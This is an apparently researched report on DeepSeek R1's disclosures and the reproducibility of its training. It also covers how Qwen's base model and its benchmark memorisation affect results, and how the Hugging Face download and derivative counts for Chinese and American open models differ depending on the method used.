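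Step 2 may have become less attractive partly because step 1 was cheaper and worked better for anyone who mainly wanted a good small model. In DeepSeek's own experiments, pure RL failed to improve its early 7B and 16B models on AIME and began to work only with larger ones. After more than 10,000 training steps of pure RL, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same base model distilled from R1 reached 72.6%.

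Other groups did carry out RL of this kind in the open. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* describes an open-source project that started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and beat DeepSeek's RL-only version on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. It used PPO rather than GRPO and dropped the penalty for drifting. In March 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, with its code and data. It reached 50% on AIME 2024 starting from the same Qwen model. These projects are better evidence than step 1 for DeepSeek's central claim that RL on checkable answers can teach a base model to reason at length, though they did not repeat R1's training at full size.

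### What DeepSeek disclosed later

On 17 September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reviewers included Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who had worked on Open-R1. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. Another reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Much of the new material is also in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* report, which can be checked against the gaps that Hugging Face identified in its launch post.

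DeepSeek now describes R1's reasoning data in detail. The main fine-tuning set has 804,745 examples, including about 395,000 in mathematics and 211,000 in code. For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each question several times, kept only correct answers, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. It also explains how human annotators and its V3 model rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style for the first training examples. Several of the prompts it used are included.

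The report explains most of the method, but it doesn't give a working link to the data needed to repeat it. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 questions, but the report lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions for RL. R1-Zero may have used a larger set that the report doesn't describe. DeepSeek also writes that it has released its fine-tuning and RL data to the public, but gives the address as "xxx", apparently a placeholder. It did send the data to the reviewers.

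Much less is public about the text DeepSeek trained the base model on. DeepSeek describes it as web pages and e-books. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it obtains proprietary datasets from other firms under contract. It may not have the right to publish those. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an AI governance researcher who criticised the Nature paper argues that structured documentation of training data should be mandatory.

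The revised report gives the learning rates, batch sizes, answer lengths and other main settings for both RL stages, for fine-tuning and for distillation. It also gives some settings by model size. For example, the initial learning rate for distillation falls from 0.0001 for the 1.5B model to 0.00002 for the 70B model. DeepSeek has largely closed the gap in settings, but not in code. It describes its RL software in words, but the code it lists as released is for running the model.

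**Computing power and data.** DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 from its base model at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. This excludes the base model, for which Hugging Face's launch post gives a figure of $5.5 million. The failed runs on small models are also useful information. But Hugging Face had asked about trade-offs, and that question remains mostly unanswered, because a few costs and failures do not show how much performance a lab would lose with, say, half the data or half the chips.

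### What Open-R1 inherited from Qwen

Hugging Face describes OpenR1-Distill-7B as "fully open and reproducible". This is true of Hugging Face's own work on the model, since the traces, code, settings and training logs are all public. But the model began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose training data Alibaba has not published. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this data matters a great deal.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. The researchers attribute Qwen's gain to GRPO's cap, which favours whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes out computer code when solving mathematics problems, and its answers are more often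 right when it does. Training with random rewards made it write code more often, which raised its score.

Nikhil Chandak and colleagues replied that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, had understated the untrained Qwen models' scores. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model learning to put its answers in the expected format. Either way, an improvement in Qwen's score is weak evidence that a new training method teaches reasoning. Hugging Face had noticed a hint of this in February 2025, when it reported that people were not getting similar gains from GRPO with Llama 3.

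In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen had memorized test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, its rate was zero. The researchers also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and on these only correct rewards produced steady improvement. MATH-500 comes from a public dataset that has been online since 2021, so the questions could have entered Qwen's training data by accident. Alibaba's reports on Qwen2.5 describe filters meant to remove such overlaps, but the filters evidently missed a lot.

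Memorisation cannot explain all of the progress. In February 2025, Hugging Face's first 7B mathematics model scored 40% on AIME 2025 problems, which were published months after Qwen2.5 came out. DeepSeek ran RL on an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before the first reasoning models appeared. The resulting model scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The comparison between OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's distilled model remains fair because both started from the same Qwen model and so had the same advantage.

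One result suggests that reasoning traces may partly bring out skills a model already has. Training on LIMO, a dataset of only 817 examples, produced strong mathematics results, which would be surprising if the examples had to teach the mathematics itself. Settling the question requires a base model whose training data outsiders can search. Ai2 released one, Olmo 3, in November 2025 and used it for RL in the style of R1-Zero. When Ai2 repeated the random-reward test on it, the model did not improve.

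## How large is the Chinese models' share of the open ecosystem, and what do the counts measure?

Chinese models are ahead of American ones in all the main download counts for the Hub. The lead is about one percentage point in the smallest estimate, and in another, China has about 60% more downloads than the US. Most of the lead comes from Qwen, especially its small models. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use a model, and they give little sign that users favour labs that disclose how they train their models.

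### Downloads and derivatives

A download on the Hub is any request for a model's files, whether a person or a program makes it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses this definition to track about 1,500 language models. If a company's testing software fetches a model every night, it adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user.

A derivative is a model whose Hub page has a tag listing another model as its base. An abandoned experiment therefore counts as much as a model used in a commercial product.

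In R1's first week, DeepSeek's eight original models (R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled ones) had about 540,000 downloads, while some 550 versions made by other people had 2.5 million. Counting only DeepSeek's own models would have missed more than 80% of the downloads.

### Four estimates

The most careful count comes from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, who had access to Hugging Face's internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day. Their recent figures include only models created within the previous year, because old software keeps loading old models that nobody is really using.

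Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads, according to Hugging Face's spring report (2026), a simpler figure that Delangue later cited. *China is winning the open source AI race*, from the news aggregator daily.dev, gives the period this figure covers and the American share. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, gives the summer report's figures by company.

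| Source | Period | Models counted | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, under a year old | All downloads of such models, one per user per day | China 17.1%, US 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | February 2025 to February 2026 | Models on the Hub | Not stated | China 41%, US 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | None, cumulative totals | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million, Europe 163 million |
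| Hugging Face's summer report, via CCPIT | 2026, up to the summer | Each company's models on the Hub | None, totals for the period | Qwen 2.045 billion, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million |

A Chinese share of 17% looks incompatible with one of 41%, but the two figures may describe much the same thing. In the data from Longpre and colleagues, 33.8% of downloads went to models from individual users and 23.8% to models from international or online groups, so more than half had no country. If we leave those out, China's share of the rest is

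$$\frac{17.1}{100 - 33.8 - 23.8} \approx 40\%$$

and the American share is about 37%. These are very close to Hugging Face's 41% and 36.5%. The periods only partly overlap, so the match could be a coincidence, but a different denominator is the most likely explanation.

Neither denominator is obviously right. The largest account in the recent data, with 16.4% of downloads, is lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models to run on home computers. The 17.1% figure leaves out Qwen models downloaded from that account, even though they are Chinese models. The same happens to repackaged American models.

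Lambert and Brand put China's share at 56%. They count only the main language models from known labs, which excludes hobbyists' models and image generators. By their figures, China overtook the US in late July 2025, and its total grew almost twelvefold in the year to March 2026, while the US total grew about fourfold.

Qwen accounts for most of this lead, with 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All other Chinese labs combined, including DeepSeek, have about 210 million, less than a third of the American total. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert writes that adoption of newer labs such as Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax looks "like a rounding error".

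The summer figure of 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen is more than twice Lambert and Brand's all-time total up to March. Part of the difference is growth, since Qwen's monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026. Hugging Face probably also counted models that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as those that turn text into numbers for search engines.

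Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads. According to Fortune (2026), this covers the past six months, but CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total that includes other platforms such as ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to the Hub. Because the sources disagree about the period, the figure isn't much use for comparison.

### What people build on Qwen

Qwen also leads in derivatives. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, according to Constellation Research, which quotes the summer report. That was 2.6 times the number based on all of Meta's models, while Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn report, says the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, so the pace had continued.

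The number of Qwen derivatives, like the number of downloads, depends on how they are counted. In March, Hugging Face reported 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's figure, in Fortune, is more than 300,000.

Lambert and Brand count new derivatives each month rather than the cumulative total. They exclude models with five downloads or fewer and copies that only convert a model for local use. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when all Chinese labs together had 70%. The February figure may have been unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but Qwen's share had generally been at least 40% since May 2025.

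The type of derivative matters as well. When Qwen's total stood at 134,553, the breakdown was as follows, with Meta's two accounts on the Hub added together:

| Base models from | Adapters | Full fine-tunes | Compressed versions | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 | 1,761 | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 | 218 | 74,703 |
| Meta | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 | 945 | 52,934 |

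About 70% of Qwen's derivatives are adapters. Without adapters, the three companies have similar totals, at about 40,000, 36,000 and 38,000. Qwen has slightly fewer full fine-tunes than either American company. An adapter can be as useful as a fine-tune but needs much less computing power, so a total made up largely of adapters represents less work than its size suggests.

Some of the most serious reuse is hard to see in these totals. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report. Each counts as only one derivative, but American developers working at that size often start from a Chinese model instead of training their own. National download totals can hide this dependence when they assign a model to the country where its releasing organisation is headquartered,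 as Lambert and Brand do.

### Testing the counts

Downloads and likes measure different things, and the most downloaded models are often ones that few people talk about. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, old model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. That is about three quarters of the summer figure for the entire Qwen family. It had only 5,156 likes, the Hub's equivalent of a bookmark. Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record, according to 凤凰网. The AI Wire reports that only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes, and no model from 2026 was in the top 25 by downloads.

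Automated software explains part of this. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, which downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests. Small models suit testing because they load quickly, and real users also need little computing power to run them. Models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the Hub's history, and models above 100 billion for 1%.

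This helps Qwen, which releases many small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The counts also leave out a lot of use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and offer it to a million customers. Cloud providers keep their own copies too, and many Chinese users get models from ModelScope. These omissions probably matter most for large models such as R1, which few people can run at home and many use through a hosting service.

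Removing repeated downloads can change which lab is ahead. Longpre and colleagues removed them and found that DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%, with R1 the most downloaded recent model. Lambert and Brand kept repeated requests and found Qwen far ahead of DeepSeek. The two studies also cover different periods and models, so repeated downloads may not fully explain the difference.

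#### Comparing models of the same size and age

To make comparisons fairer, Lambert and Brand introduced the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

$$\text{RAM}(m,t) = \frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

Here $D(m,t)$ is the number of downloads model $m$ has $t$ days after release, and $C_{10}(b,t)$ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among the leading models in its size class $b$. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at that age. The score uses tenth place rather than an average because one extremely popular model would distort an average.

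Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 166,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth-highest count for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters at that age was about 24,000, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was 166,000 / 24,000, or about 7. After 60 days its score was about 4. These scores are strong but not exceptional, since DeepSeek's small model for reading text in images scored 12.7 after seven days.

The best-performing large model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI. It scored 19 after seven days and 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.4 after seven days and 0.6 after 90. Part of the gap exists because DeepSeek's model was in a size class with a higher cutoff. But GPT-OSS 120B also had far more raw downloads in the first week, with 429,000 against 25,000 for DeepSeek V3.2.

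RAM corrects for size and age but not for automated downloads, and V3.2 shows how unstable the result can be. After 90 days it had 648,000 downloads, few enough to look like a failure. By 23 May 2026, when Lambert and Brand compiled their list of top models, it was still less than 180 days old but had 16 million, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. The increase could have come from real users who adopted it late or from a few automated systems downloading the files repeatedly.

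#### Checking against actual use

Lambert and Brand accept that downloads are a noisy measure but reply that usage data show the same trend. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and records how much text each processes. Among the leading open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months and was 72.7% in January 2026.

The OpenRouter figures are good evidence of the national trend, because a test program that only downloads a model's files generates no text there, but they don't support the ranking of labs by downloads. DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model text in January and Xiaomi had 27.2%, with most of Xiaomi's share coming from one model released the month before. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in July 2026, open or closed, were all Chinese. The labs named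 there are Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and do not include Qwen, which dominates downloads.

OpenRouter also has an unusual set of users. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its selection of models is limited and its figures overrepresent models that people cannot easily get through another service. A company with its own contract with OpenAI or Anthropic has little need for OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues also cite a late-2025 estimate that closed models had 80% of all usage and 95% of revenue, so a large share of the open ecosystem is a much smaller share of all AI use.

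### Does adoption reward transparency?

The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's position to regular releases, models in many sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. All three make a model easier to use without requiring the developer to publish its training data.

Of the three, the range of sizes probably matters most. DeepSeek has used the equally permissive MIT licence since R1, but it concentrates on a few very large models and has far fewer downloads than Qwen. Among models above 250 billion parameters, where its main models compete, DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Qwen leads among models below 10 billion, with 44%, and these account for about three quarters of all the downloads. Frequent releases also help, because engagement with an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

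Users have moved towards models with undisclosed training data. In a hand-labelled sample of popular models, Longpre and colleagues found that models with documented and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Because these are shares of downloads, they reflect what people chose as well as what labs released. Permissive licences held up much better, and models with them still made up 55% of downloads in 2025.

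The share had already fallen to 53.5% in 2024, before R1 came out, so Chinese labs did not start the decline. Part of the decline reflects a change in the kind of model people want. In the early years, about three quarters of downloads were of small models for classifying and searching text, such as Google's BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Modern chatbots need far more text, and their developers have more commercial and legal reasons to keep the sources private.

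Ai2's fully open models offer a more direct but imperfect test. They had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen gained about 617 million between September 2025 and March 2026, roughly 40 times as many in a slightly shorter period. Qwen's total of 942 million would be an unfair comparison because it goes back to 2023.

Ai2 probably has fewer downloads than Qwen because it offers fewer and somewhat weaker models, not because it is more open. It still had more downloads than IBM's Granite models (8.6 million over the same months). Publishing training data does not seem to deter users, but it does not attract them in large numbers either. GPT-OSS 120B did extremely well even though OpenAI kept its training data private.

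Most people who download a model want to run or adapt it. The weights are enough for that, and for much academic research. 凤凰网 reported that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models were three times as common as papers that used only closed ones. Far fewer researchers need the training data, and an experiment like Ai2's random-reward test on Olmo 3 adds almost nothing to a download count.
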